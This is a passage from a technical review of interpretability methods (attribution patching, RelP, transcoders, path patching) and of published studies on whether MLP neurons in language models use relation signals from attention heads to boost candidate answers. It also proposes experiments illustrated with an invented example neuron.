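With hundreds of thousands of neurons, tracing every path by hand is impossible. Activation patching replaces a component's output with its value from another prompt and measures the effect, but it requires a separate run of the model for each component. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once:

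estimated effect = (value on the other prompt − value on this prompt) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the outcome changes as the component's output changes. The outcome is usually a difference between logits, but it can also be a neuron's pre-activation or the average logit of R. The method needs only one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates gradients for the whole network.

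A gradient gives only the slope at one point. In the example, the bias alone puts the neuron's input at −0.7, where GELU's slope is about 0.02. Multiplying this slope by the 2.3 units of added input predicts a rise in activation of about 0.05. The actual rise is 1.68, because GELU is much steeper at higher inputs.

Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along the whole path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

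credit for input i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

F is the outcome, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, the average slope is 0.73, so the relation heads get a credit of 1.1 × 0.73 = 0.80. The credits add up to 1.68, the full rise from the baseline. This property is called completeness, but the word has a different meaning in circuit evaluation.

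The relation heads account for 48% of the total, exactly their linear share. Integrated gradients therefore gives no more information than the simple sum for the direct inputs of a single ungated neuron. It becomes useful when a signal passes through several neurons or a gate.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the average slope from a limited number of points. Arora and colleagues used ten, which takes ten backward passes, and they describe the method as noisy in deep models. They also point out that it originally attributed a network's output to its inputs, and that several versions now exist for internal components. One version gradually changes the embeddings of the whole prompt, while another changes only the component's activation. Because they follow different paths, they can assign different credit to the same neuron.

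### RelP and the half rule

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) needs only one backward pass. It replaces the ordinary gradient with one computed by treating parts of the model as constant. This doesn't change the model's predictions, because it affects only the backward pass.

| Part of the model | What RelP does in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Holds the divisor constant |
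| Attention | Holds the attention weights constant |
| GELU or Swish | Holds the ratio of output to input constant |
| Gate | Divides the gradient of the product by two |

In the example, the ratio of output to input is 1.51 / 1.6, or about 0.945. The relation heads contribute 1.1 × 0.945 = 1.04, the other heads contribute 0.66 from the relation tokens and 0.09 from the subject tokens, earlier neurons contribute 0.38, and the bias contributes −0.66. These sum to the activation, 1.51. RelP counts the bias as a contributor, whereas integrated gradients treated it as part of the baseline. Both methods divide the credit among the other inputs in the same proportions.

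The half rule corrects double counting in gated neurons. Suppose one head supplies all of w_gate · x = 2 and another supplies all of w_in · x = 3. Swish turns the 2 into 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. If we multiply each head's contribution by its gradient, holding the Swish ratio constant, each head gets 5.28, and the total is twice the activation. Dividing by two gives each head 2.64. Arora and colleagues prove that under this rule the credits add up to the activation. For a simple product such as 2 × 3, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also gives each factor half the credit.

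This equal split is a convention, since removing either head would reduce the activation to zero. It can also be misleading when comparing two prompts. If the gate is equally open on both prompts and only the second head's contribution changes, from 0 to 3, that head causes the entire change of 5.28, but the half rule assigns it only 2.64. For a boosting neuron in a Llama model, examining the sums for w_gate and w_in separately before combining them into one score is therefore worthwhile.

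To test RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared its estimates with the results of activation patching. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

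These correlations are for the outputs of whole layers at each position, so they don't show that RelP's scores are accurate for single neurons. RelP also doesn't always beat ordinary gradients. Arora and colleagues tested it on a five-task benchmark for finding the important connections between heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1. The benchmark measures how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model's behaviour, with zero being a perfect score. RelP and a method based on ordinary gradients both averaged 0.08.

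Researchers also have to choose RelP's rules to fit the model. One optional rule for linear layers emphasises positive contributions over negative ones, which would be a poor choice if some heads reduce the neuron's activation. Yao and colleagues use RelP only to find candidate neurons, then intervene on those neurons to check that they matter.

### Heads hidden between neurons

Gradients can also measure the connection between two neurons. Arora and colleagues define its strength as the first neuron's activation multiplied by the RelP gradient of the second neuron's activation with respect to the first's. They calculate both a total effect, which includes paths through other neurons in between, and a direct effect, which excludes those paths by blocking the gradient at the intervening MLP layers.

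This "direct" effect can still pass through attention heads. A neuron at the word "sport" can affect a neuron at END only if some head carries its signal there, but the circuit shows a single line between the two neurons. A connection with a strength of 0.6 could therefore run through a relation head, which would be compatible with direct composition, or equally through a head that raises no sport, which would count against it.

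Yao and colleagues recover the missing heads by intervening twice. They first change the earlier neuron and measure the effect. Then they repeat the change while holding what one head copies from that neuron's position at its original value. Any effect that disappears the second time must have gone through that head. For example, if changing a neuron at "sport" lowers a boosting neuron's activation by 0.5, but by only 0.1 when a relation head's copied value is fixed, the head carries 0.4 of the effect. They describe this method as similar to path patching, which can test the hypotheses more directly. Because the neuron is nonlinear, the amounts for different heads needn't add up to the total effect.

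### Transcoders

The methods so far keep the model's own neurons, many of which are polysemantic. Dunefsky and colleagues instead train a transcoder, a wider replacement for an MLP layer in which only a few units are active at a time. For an input x, its output is

TC(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Like a neuron, each unit has an input vector (a row of W_enc) and an output vector (a column of W_dec). Training minimises the squared difference between TC(x) and the real layer's output, so a transcoder, unlike a sparse autoencoder, models how the layer turns its input into its output. The loss also includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the units' activations, which makes most units inactive on any given token.

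The contribution of one transcoder unit to a later one is the first unit's activation on the prompt multiplied by the dot product of its output vector with the later unit's input vector. The dot product is the same for every prompt, so researchers can read possible connections from the weights. This is also true of ordinary neurons, as the term g_n (w · w_out,n) in the formula shows, but transcoders have the advantage that fewer units are active and more of them have a recognisable meaning. In a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M, researchers could interpret 41 of 50 randomly chosen units and considered another 8 possibly interpretable.

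One way to read a unit's input weights is to take the dot product of its input vector with every token's embedding. For one unit in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames.

The researchers also tested whether they could use such connections to work out what a unit does without seeing text that activates it. For a unit in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, they traced contributions from units for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it was active on semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". The texts that activated it most confirmed the guess. The same approach could show whether a unit that boosts countries gets its input from units for particular countries or from a unit for the word "country".

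As with neurons, the weights show only which connections are possible, so a researcher needs activations on real prompts to find out which ones the model uses.

The main drawback is reconstruction error, the difference between the transcoder's output and the real layer's. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that this error may contain important information. It could be a particular problem here because, if thousands of neurons each raise the sports' logits slightly, the penalty on activations favors representing the boost with a few strong units or leaving part of it out. A researcher can check for this by calculating the error's direct effect on the average logit of R. If the real layer raises the sports' logits by 2.0 on average and the transcoder raises them by 1.4, the units don't account for the remaining 0.6.

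A transcoder with no error on the prompts under study would show what information in the residual stream is sufficient for the boost, but it would not settle a question about individual neurons, because a different set of units can produce the same output. Transcoders also take time to train. Dunefsky and colleagues trained them for GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, and a single training run for the largest model took about three and a half hours. Covering Pythia-2.8b would take one transcoder for each of its 32 layers.

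### What frozen attention leaves out

The pre-activation formula, RelP and the tracing method for transcoders all hold attention weights constant, so they can show what a head copied to END but not why it attended where it did. As a result, an effect of the relation can look like an effect of the subject.

For example, the attention that head 2 in layer 17 of Pythia-2.8b pays to the subject depends on the relation. Suppose its attention weight on the athlete's name is 0.2 on a sport prompt and 0.6 on a country prompt, and the vector it copies would contribute 1.0 to a neuron at full attention. Its contribution then rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The formula assigns all of this to the subject tokens, although the change of relation caused the increase.

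Such cases are easy to detect in these prompts because the subject comes before the relation, as in "LeBron James plays the sport of" and "LeBron James is from the country of". Heads attend only to their own and earlier positions, so the vectors at the subject tokens are identical on both prompts. Apart from changes in k, any difference in what a head contributes from those tokens must come from its attention weights. This doesn't hold for the relation tokens, where the vectors change too, or for wordings such as "The sport that Michael Jordan plays is", where the relation comes first.

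To find out why the attention changed, we can trace a head's attention scores back to earlier components. A token's score, before the softmax, is the dot product of a query vector, which the head computes from the stream at END, and a key vector, which it computes from the stream at that token. If we hold the key fixed, the score is a linear function of the normalised stream at END, so we can split it among those components as we would a pre-activation. This could reveal that a relation head in layer 13 makes head 2 in layer 17 attend to the athlete. The split is exact for the score but not for the attention weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on every token's score.

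## What published experiments indicate

Researchers have tested parts of this question, mostly on whole MLP layers or on neurons not selected for boosting candidates. Their results suggest that MLP layers at END depend on information that attention heads move there, and that some neurons respond to the type of answer requested. The evidence is much weaker on whether relation heads drive boosting neurons and whether those neurons read candidates or the relation.

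### Rebuilding an MLP's output from the heads

If an MLP layer mainly strengthens or weakens what attention heads have written, its output should resemble a weighted sum of their outputs. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested this on 225 prompts (15 wordings for each of 15 countries), such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". Their most detailed results are for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, but they also studied larger GPT-2 models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B.

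For each layer, they fitted the equation

MLP output ≈ b + Σ_h c_h × (output of head h) + c_r × (stream before the layer)

The sum covers the heads in the same layer, which write before the MLP in GPT-2. The scalar coefficients c_h and the vector b are the same for all prompts. The MLP adds more of what head h wrote when c_h is positive and cancels part of it when c_h is negative.

Head 8 in layer 9 copies the country's name to END, and its weights also map some country names to their capitals. Its coefficient of 0.08 is the highest in the layer. Head 2 has a coefficient of 0.04 and the stream 0.05, while the other ten heads have negative coefficients, down to −0.64 for head 11. Lv and colleagues conclude that the MLP makes the country stand out. If so, it does this mainly by cancelling other heads' output, because it adds only 8% of head 8's output.

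To check the fit, the researchers replaced the MLP outputs with the fitted ones and compared the resulting model with the original. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.21, and the average logits of the right capital were 13.08 and 13.15. This is a close match, but the prompts are so similar that the MLP outputs may hardly differ between them. Replacing each output with its average over the 225 prompts might match the original almost as well, so it would be a useful comparison.

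These results favour direct composition in a loose sense, because they suggest that the MLP works on head outputs. However, the fit can't isolate the contribution of relation heads. Every prompt asks for a capital, and a relation head writes much the same vector whatever the subject. Suppose a head writes the same vector v on all 225 prompts and the MLP responds by adding 0.5v. A coefficient of 0.5 with b = 0 fits this perfectly, but so does a coefficient of 0 with b = 0.5v. The coefficients reflect only differences between prompts, which here are differences in country and wording. The layer's response to being asked about capitals can therefore end up in b.

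The search for important heads has a similar limitation. Lv and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over all prompts, which removes the country but keeps the relation. A head that carried only the relation would therefore have seemed unimportant. When they put the country first, as in "France's capital is", head 8 in layer 7 became more influential. It attends to the word "capital", so it may be a relation head, but they did not investigate its role further.

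Researchers can also look for amplifying neurons without running prompts. Gerstner and Schütze did this in 12 models by comparing each neuron's input weights (w_in) with its output weights (w_out). When the two point in similar directions, the neuron adds more of what it detects. A boosting neuron with this property might read the average candidate and write it back more strongly.

The comparison doesn't show which component supplied the signal, and it is weak evidence about what the signal contains. If the relation's vector points in the same direction as the average candidate, a neuron that reads either one will look like an amplifier. Low similarity doesn't show that a neuron explicitly uses the relation, because the neuron can read some candidates and write towards others.

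### Facts that need both attention and late MLP layers

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, studied the dependence on heads by changing weights instead of activations. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films. They then ran the original model, replacing selected weight matrices with those from the fine-tuned model at chosen token positions. If the original model can then complete a new fact, those matrices are enough to supply what it was missing.

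Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the final token (END) recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, measured as how often the right name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. Using them everywhere else left accuracy near zero. The results were similar with a question whose last token was neither a preposition nor a word for the relation, so the effect depends on the final position rather than on a word such as "in".

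To find out which parts mattered at END, the researchers compared two fine-tuned models. One was trained on each pair of actors in only one order, for example "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage". The other was trained on both orders. Language models that learn a fact in one order generally can't complete it in the other, so a prompt that names Cage first tests a fact that only the second model has learned, although both have learned the format.

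In Gemma and Llama 3, the MLP layers and the W_O matrices, which determine what attention heads write to the residual stream, accounted for most of the difference at END. These were the weights in the last quarter of the layers. The rest of the attention mechanism made little difference once both models had learned the format. Changing the MLP layers without W_O was noticeably less effective than changing both.

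This could mean that the MLP neurons had learned to read what the heads now wrote, which would support composition with attention heads. It could also mean that heads and MLP layers each added part of the answer's score. If a name needs 5 more logits to enter the top five, and W_O and the MLP layers can each add 3, both are needed. Nief and colleagues did not try to interpret the components they found.

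Their term "relation-specific" refers to a particular pair of actors. All the pairs share one relation, having appeared in a film together, so the experiment can't show whether an MLP neuron distinguishes one relation from another. It does suggest that late MLP layers at END can help supply an answer for a particular subject, unlike the broad boosts that Chughtai and colleagues measured. The difference might come from the model, because this mechanism at END was much weaker in Pythia-2.8b and GPT2-XL than in Gemma and Llama 3. It might also come from fine-tuning, which may not store facts the way the original training does.

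### One push towards capitals for every country

The vector b in the fitted equation is informative in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Applying the unembedding to the residual stream at END gives the country a higher probability than its capital before this layer's MLP adds its output, and a lower probability afterwards. Yet the MLP's output is almost perpendicular to both attribute directions, with cosine similarities of 0.048 for the country and 0.034 for the capital.

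Lv and colleagues therefore looked only at the part of the output in the plane containing the two directions. They compared it with u_capital − u_country, the vector from the country to the capital. The cosine similarity was 0.361 for the whole MLP output and 0.946 for b alone. With the country first in the prompt, the figure for b was 0.944.

Since b is the same for France and Japan, it can't favour Paris over Tokyo. It pushes the residual stream from countries in general towards capitals in general, while heads such as head 8 in layer 9 provide information about the particular country. The split is similar in Pythia-2.8b, where MLP layers promote much the same answers for every subject.

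The cosine similarity of 0.946 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the plane contains well under 1% of the squared length of the MLP's output. A random direction in any plane also has a similarity of at least 0.946 with a given direction in that plane about 10% of the time. Agreement across many countries is stronger evidence, but the countries share one b, so they aren't independent tests. The corresponding similarities were 0.661 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.821 in GPT-2 Large and 0.635 for a task about which company developed a product, each in the layer where the researchers located the change.

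The comparison is also between a capital and a country, so it doesn't measure whether capitals rise above unrelated words. The last layer's MLP has the opposite effect. Its constant part points towards a frequency-weighted average of all tokens, and subtracting that part raised the right capital's probability from 15.51% to 25.93% in GPT-2 Small. A boosting neuron in the last layer would therefore counteract the overall effect of its layer.

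The push towards capitals is consistent with both hypotheses about content. Neurons might produce it because the prompt specifies the capital relation, or because head 8 in layer 9 has already written some capitals. Finding out what makes the push appear or disappear would require a second relation, but each fit covers only one.

### Neurons that favour capitals

Arora and colleagues found a similar push in individual neurons of a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked it 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital.

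The researchers used RelP to rank neurons by their contribution to the sum of the five highest logits. If a neuron equally raises the logits of several capitals in the top five, its effect counts toward this sum, whereas equal effects cancel in a difference between two logits, such as those of two verbs. After excluding 12 neurons by hand, the researchers kept those that contributed at least 0.5% of the sum. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

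| Group | Number of neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31 |

The groups match categories that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found earlier in a different model. Their study used cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to several later layers. Because both studies found "say a capital" units, using different methods and models, these units are less likely to be a by-product of either method.

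The names of the groups suggest a path from a representation of the word "capital" to neurons that make the names of capitals more likely outputs. That would support the view that the model uses the relation explicitly, because some early neurons in the "capital" group apparently respond to the concept rather than to a list of cities. But the description of one layer 19 neuron in the group mentions Washington, D.C., so the signal for "capital" may already include particular candidate answers.

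A language model wrote the descriptions. An earlier project generated 20 for each neuron and kept the one that best helped another model predict the neuron's activations. Such a description summarises the texts on which a neuron is active, so it can't show whether the neuron responds to the relation or to a list of capitals.

To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of all neurons in a group by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes matched the groups' supposed roles. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

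The most influential "say a capital" neuron is number 8079 in layer 23. Its description is the word "is" in references to state capitals. In a test across all 50 questions, multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2 was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them. A single neuron can therefore have a large effect on which type of answer the model gives.

This neuron is a good candidate for a boosting neuron, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The researchers tracked only the probabilities of the right capital, the state and the city in the question. The neuron could have promoted all state capitals, promoted only the right one, or suppressed the names of states. A modest effect can also change the top answer. If "Austin" leads "Texas" by 0.5, reducing that lead by 0.6 puts "Texas" ahead.

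The traced circuit also doesn't identify the attention heads that carry signals between neurons at different positions. These could be relation heads or heads that don't promote any capital cities.

### Neurons selected by relation

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity identifies the relation, rather than starting from answers. They used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 12 relations, each with more than 300 facts. A typical prompt was "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:".

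For each relation, the researchers took prompts that the model answered correctly and mixed in four times as many prompts about other relations. They scored every neuron by how well its output separated the two sets, and treated the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons as specific to that relation. Most were in the middle layers. To see whether these neurons mattered, the researchers set the neurons' outputs to zero and tested the model on 50 facts not used to select them.

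Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons had little effect. In the 7B model, sensitivity varied a great deal between relations. For the constellation that a star belongs to, switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy from 80% to 50%. For people's occupations, accuracy was still about 20% with 50,000 neurons switched off.

The neurons usually worked in combination. The 7B model still answered 103 test prompts correctly when the researchers switched off the top 1,000 neurons, but failed on them when they switched off the top 3,000. When they switched off only the additional 2,000, the model failed on just 25 of the 103. This fits the concern that a boost may be spread so thinly across neurons that removing any one of them has no visible effect.

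Liu and colleagues argue that the fall in accuracy on new facts must be due to the relation because the test prompts share no subjects or answers with the prompts used for selection, but in the CEO relation, for example, all the subjects are companies and all the prompts use the same kind of wording. A neuron that detects companies would separate these prompts from questions about people or stars, and switching it off could damage the answers to new questions about companies.

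The researchers' follow-up supports this explanation for some neurons. They applied the same method to types of subject and found considerable overlap between the neurons for "company" and those for the CEO relation, and between the neurons for landmarks and those for a landmark's continent. Most neurons belonged to either a relation or a type of subject but not both, so the overlap explains only part of the result. The relations for a person's mother and father shared 2,053 of their 3,000 selected neurons, but they also shared many subjects.

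Switching off the neurons, which had been selected on English prompts, also reduced accuracy on most relations in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. This makes it less likely that they simply respond to English wording. They could still respond to candidates, because many names are similar across languages and the models may handle them in a shared form.

The method also can't show whether the neurons have their effect at END. It averages each neuron's output over all the tokens of a prompt, so a neuron active only at "CEO" can score as high as one active at END. Switching neurons off throughout the prompt doesn't distinguish between these positions either.

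This study uses the word "neuron" more broadly, for each value that the up, gate and down projections produce. A gated neuron therefore counts twice, once for w_in · x and once for w_gate · x. The down projection's outputs make up about 16% of the units in Llama-2-7B, although they are coordinates of the MLP's output rather than single neurons.

Overall, the results are good evidence that some MLP units depend on the kind of question, and they somewhat favor the view that these units use the relation explicitly. They don't show that the units boost candidate answers, since a neuron can detect a relation without making the answers that fit it more likely.

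### How the relation gets to the last token

Neurons can use the relation explicitly only if it is present at END in a form they can read. Popovič and Färber's classifiers show that head outputs contain enough information to identify the relation. In their comparison of source tokens, little of this information came directly from the subject. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 91% to 65% when the classifiers received only the part of the heads' outputs that came from the subject's last token. Guessing among the five relations would give 20%.

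Popovič and Färber used varied sentences from an existing dataset rather than fixed wordings. They gave the model a text with two blanks to fill in and examined the position just before the second missing name. Words typical of a relation clearly explained only 5% to 8% of the classifiers' errors, so the classifiers seem to rely on more than a few telltale words.

Accuracy varied between relations when the researchers made the task harder by including 16 relations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of". Classifiers were generally less precise for relations with more possible answers. One possible explanation is that heads represent a relation through its candidate answers, since a list of a few dozen constellations is more distinctive than a list of everything that can be part of something. Another is that "part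 of" is a vaguer relation and so harder for the model to recognise. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate such explanations.

A classifier would also succeed if the attention heads wrote only lists of candidates, because a list of sports differs from a list of countries. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that the signal travels through attention heads, but it does not show what the signal represents or whether MLP neurons use the information that a classifier can extract.

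Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, intervened at END instead. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP block with its output from another prompt and measured the change in Y, the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. Their sensitivity measure is

sensitivity = average of (Y − Y_swap)² / (2 × variance of Y)

A sensitivity of 0.214 means that the swap typically changes Y by √(2 × 0.214), or about 0.65 standard deviations. The main comparison used 150 prompts about 47 subjects that appear with at least three relations, and varied whether the other prompt had the same relation or the same subject.

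| Block in GPT-2 Small | Both different | Same relation, different subject | Same subject, different relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 0 | 0.214 | 0.081 | 0.172 |
| Attention, layer 9 | 0.067 | little change | 0.014 |

The output of the first MLP layer thus depends much more on the relation than on the subject. To see how this affects the answer, Guo and colleagues repeated the swap while holding late blocks at their normal outputs. Holding both the late attention and late MLP blocks removed 82% of the effect. Of those 82 percentage points, 57 were specific to the late MLP blocks, 17 were specific to late attention, and 8 were common to both.

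Late MLP layers therefore respond to a signal that starts in the first MLP layer at the same position. This favours explicit relation use and suggests a route that at least partly bypasses relation heads. But the researchers swapped whole blocks, so the result doesn't identify any neurons. The blocks in between also weren't held fixed, so the signal could have reached the late MLP layers indirectly, by changing what some middle-layer head copied to END.

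The relation signal may simply come from the prompt's last word, since the first MLP layer has access to the last token's embedding and different relations often end in different words. In one example, replacing the layer's output for "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the right answer, "Yahoo", from first place to 95th. The swap replaced a signal from "by" with one from "in", which may have been enough to disrupt the answer. Guo and colleagues describe the signal's content as the relation or the template. The last word can't provide this signal when every prompt ends in "of", as in most of Chughtai and colleagues' dataset.

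The importance of the first MLP layer also varies between models. In the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important early block was the first attention block. This is compatible with relation information entering early through attention heads rather than MLP neurons.

The choice of Y limits what the late MLP result can show about boosting. If the wrong answer in Y is another candidate, boosting both answers equally leaves Y unchanged, so the effect must come from neurons that distinguish between them.

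### Which parts of the question each study tested

None of the studies in the table changed what a relation head writes and then measured the response of a neuron known to boost many candidates. "Route" means the components that supply a neuron's input, and "content" means the distinction between candidates and the relation.

| Study | Position measured | Route tested | Content tested |
|---|---|---|---|
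| Lv and colleagues | END | Partly: fitted whole MLP outputs to head outputs, without isolating relation heads | No: one relation per fit |
| Gerstner and Schütze | None: compared weights | No | Partly: similarity of what a neuron reads and writes |
| Nief and colleagues | First actor's name and END | Partly: swapped head output weights and MLP weights | No: one relation |
| Arora and colleagues | All positions | Partly: links between neurons, without identifying heads | Partly: descriptions and steering, without separating "capital" from a list of capitals |
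| Liu and colleagues | Average over all tokens | No | Partly: compared relations, without controlling for subject type or candidates |
| Popovič and Färber | Just before the answer | Partly: what heads bring, not what neurons read | No: a list of candidates could also identify the relation |
| Guo and colleagues | END | Partly: from early blocks to late MLP blocks | Partly: relation against subject, without controlling for the last word |

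## Experiments that would separate the hypotheses

The experiments proposed below would test both hypotheses on known boosting neurons. They test the route first and then the content of the signal. One neuron may not be typical, so each experiment should cover a sample, such as the 100 neurons with the highest boosting scores.

The examples reuse the invented neuron from the section on tracing, which has an activation of 1.51 when the prompt asks for a sport.

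### Patching the path from the relation heads

Path patching replaces a component's output with its value from another prompt, but only as seen by one chosen receiver. The rest of the model still gets the original output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to find out which attention heads in GPT-2 Small influence one another. With relation heads as the senders and one neuron as the receiver, the procedure is:

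1. Run the model on "LeBron James plays the sport of" and record the output of every component at END.
2. Do the same for "LeBron James is from the country of".
3. Recompute the neuron's input on the sport prompt, using the relation heads' outputs from the country prompt and leaving everything else unchanged.
4. Record the neuron's new pre-activation and activation.

The researcher then repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other heads that read the relation tokens and for earlier neurons. It is also worth running the patch in reverse, from the sport prompt into the country prompt. The invented neuron would give these results:

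| Outputs taken from the other prompt | Contribution (sport / country) | Activation on the sport prompt | Activation on the country prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.51 | −0.08 |
| Relation heads | 1.1 / 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Other heads, from the relation tokens | 0.7 / 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Earlier MLP neurons | 0.4 / 0.2 | 1.29 | 0.00 |
| Other heads, from the subject tokens | 0.1 / 0.1 | 1.51 | −0.08 |

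Direct composition predicts that the relation heads have the largest effect in both directions, as they do here. The patch removes 67% of the difference between the two activations in one direction but restores only 45% of it in the other, because GELU makes the effects of the inputs depend on each other. In the pre-activation, the relation heads account for 1.0 of 1.8 in both directions.

Because the pre-activation is a sum, these results could be calculated from the recorded contributions, apart from changes in normalisation. Interventions are needed when a signal passes through other neurons on the way. Wang and colleagues held the other heads at their original outputs but recomputed the MLP layers between sender and receiver, so their version includes paths through those layers. Direct composition covers only the last step to the neuron, so testing it requires holding the earlier neurons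 fixed as well. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the relation heads' influence passes through earlier neurons.

The choice of replacement can also change the result substantially. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), which extended the method to any set of paths, lists several options, including values from another prompt, an average over prompts, and zero. In GPT-2 Small, Guo and colleagues found that replacing the first MLP layer's output at END with a value from another prompt had 2.31 times the effect of setting it to zero, on their sensitivity scale. Suppose the relation heads lowered the invented neuron's pre-activation by 0.5 on the country prompt. The patch would then reduce the neuron's activation to 0, while setting the heads' output to zero would leave it at 0.35. Testing replacements from several other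 relations, as well as zero, would show whether the heads supply a signal for sport or whether the signal for "country" suppresses the neuron.

Two comparisons help show that an effect is specific. One patches randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The other applies the original patch to matched neurons, which don't boost sports but are in the same layer and have similar average activations and input weights of similar length. If these neurons respond just as strongly, the relation heads may be driving the whole layer rather than the boosting neurons in particular.

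Facts about the athlete can also reach a relation head through the relation tokens. To prevent this, the researcher can block attention from the relation tokens to the subject tokens in both runs, as Chughtai and colleagues did in Pythia-6.9b. If a neuron responds to the relation heads just as strongly after the block, it isn't responding to facts about the athlete that arrive this way.

This experiment can't identify the content of the signal, because changing "sport" to "country" changes the relation and the candidates together.

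### Measuring the neuron and not the answer

Damaging the relation heads and checking whether the model still names the right sport could be misleading, because other components often make up for the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this self-repair on factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its outputs on other prompts. Attention layer 20 then contributed more to the original answer, and many later MLP layers, which normally lower the answer's score, lowered it less. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues switched off the three heads that did most to pick the right name in a sentence, and the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names shrank by only 5%.

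Layers after the neuron can't affect its activation, so recording the activation avoids any repair in those layers. Repair can still happen before the signal reaches the neuron. If the relation heads are in layer 18 and the neuron is in layer 22, a head in layer 20 could replace some of the missing input. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the compensating layer restores only the effect on the logits or also the information that later layers would have used. Path patching prevents layer 20 from compensating by holding its output at the original value.

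Yao and colleagues also used their double intervention to measure how much of a head's effect on the answer passes through a later neuron, by restoring the neuron's original activation the second time. If changing the relation heads lowers the average logit of the sports by 2.0, but by only 1.7 with the neuron restored, then 0.3 of that 2.0 drop passes through the neuron. Later layers can distort this figure, so it should only supplement the measurement of the neuron itself.

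### Scaling the signal in steps

Replacing a signal shows the neuron's response at only two values of that signal. A researcher can measure the response at more values by multiplying the relation heads' signal by a series of factors, again changing only what the neuron receives. The table shows this scaling for the relation heads' signal on the sport prompt, first with the neuron's other inputs from that prompt and then with its other inputs from the country prompt.

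| Factor | Activation with other inputs from the sport prompt | Activation with other inputs from the country prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 2.12 | 1.23 |

The activation becomes positive once the factor passes 0.27 if the other inputs come from the country prompt, but if they come from the sport prompt, the neuron is active even without the relation heads. A neuron with a more negative bias might be inactive in both cases until the factor is close to 1, and removing either group of heads would then make it inactive.

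Real prompts can be used to check the curve. If the relation heads write only 60% as strongly for some new wording, the neuron's activation should be near the curve's value at a factor of 0.6. A large difference would mean that another component also responds to the new wording.

Factors well above 1 may put the neuron in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the range should stay close to values recorded on real prompts. A suitable control adds a random vector of the same length. This control is weak in Pythia-2.8b, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the neuron's input weights. A stronger control adds the output of relation heads for another category, such as universities, rescaled to the same length.

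### Splitting what the heads write

Once a researcher knows that relation heads drive a neuron, the next step is to divide their output into candidates and everything else. Let o be the sum of the relation heads' outputs at END, and let U be the matrix whose columns are the attribute directions of R. The part of o along those directions is

o_R = U (UᵀU)⁻¹ Uᵀ o

The vector o_R is the combination of the attribute directions closest to o. The remainder, o − o_R, is perpendicular to every attribute direction, so it doesn't directly raise or lower any candidate's score. In the example, o_R supplies 0.3 of the heads' contribution of 1.1 to the neuron, and the remainder supplies 0.8.

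| What the neuron receives from the relation heads | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 1.6 | 1.51 |
| Only the remainder | 1.3 | 1.17 |
| Only the part along attribute directions | 0.8 | 0.63 |

The relation heads drive this neuron, so its route is direct composition. Nearly three quarters of what the heads supply lies outside the attribute directions, so the content is mostly not candidate answers.

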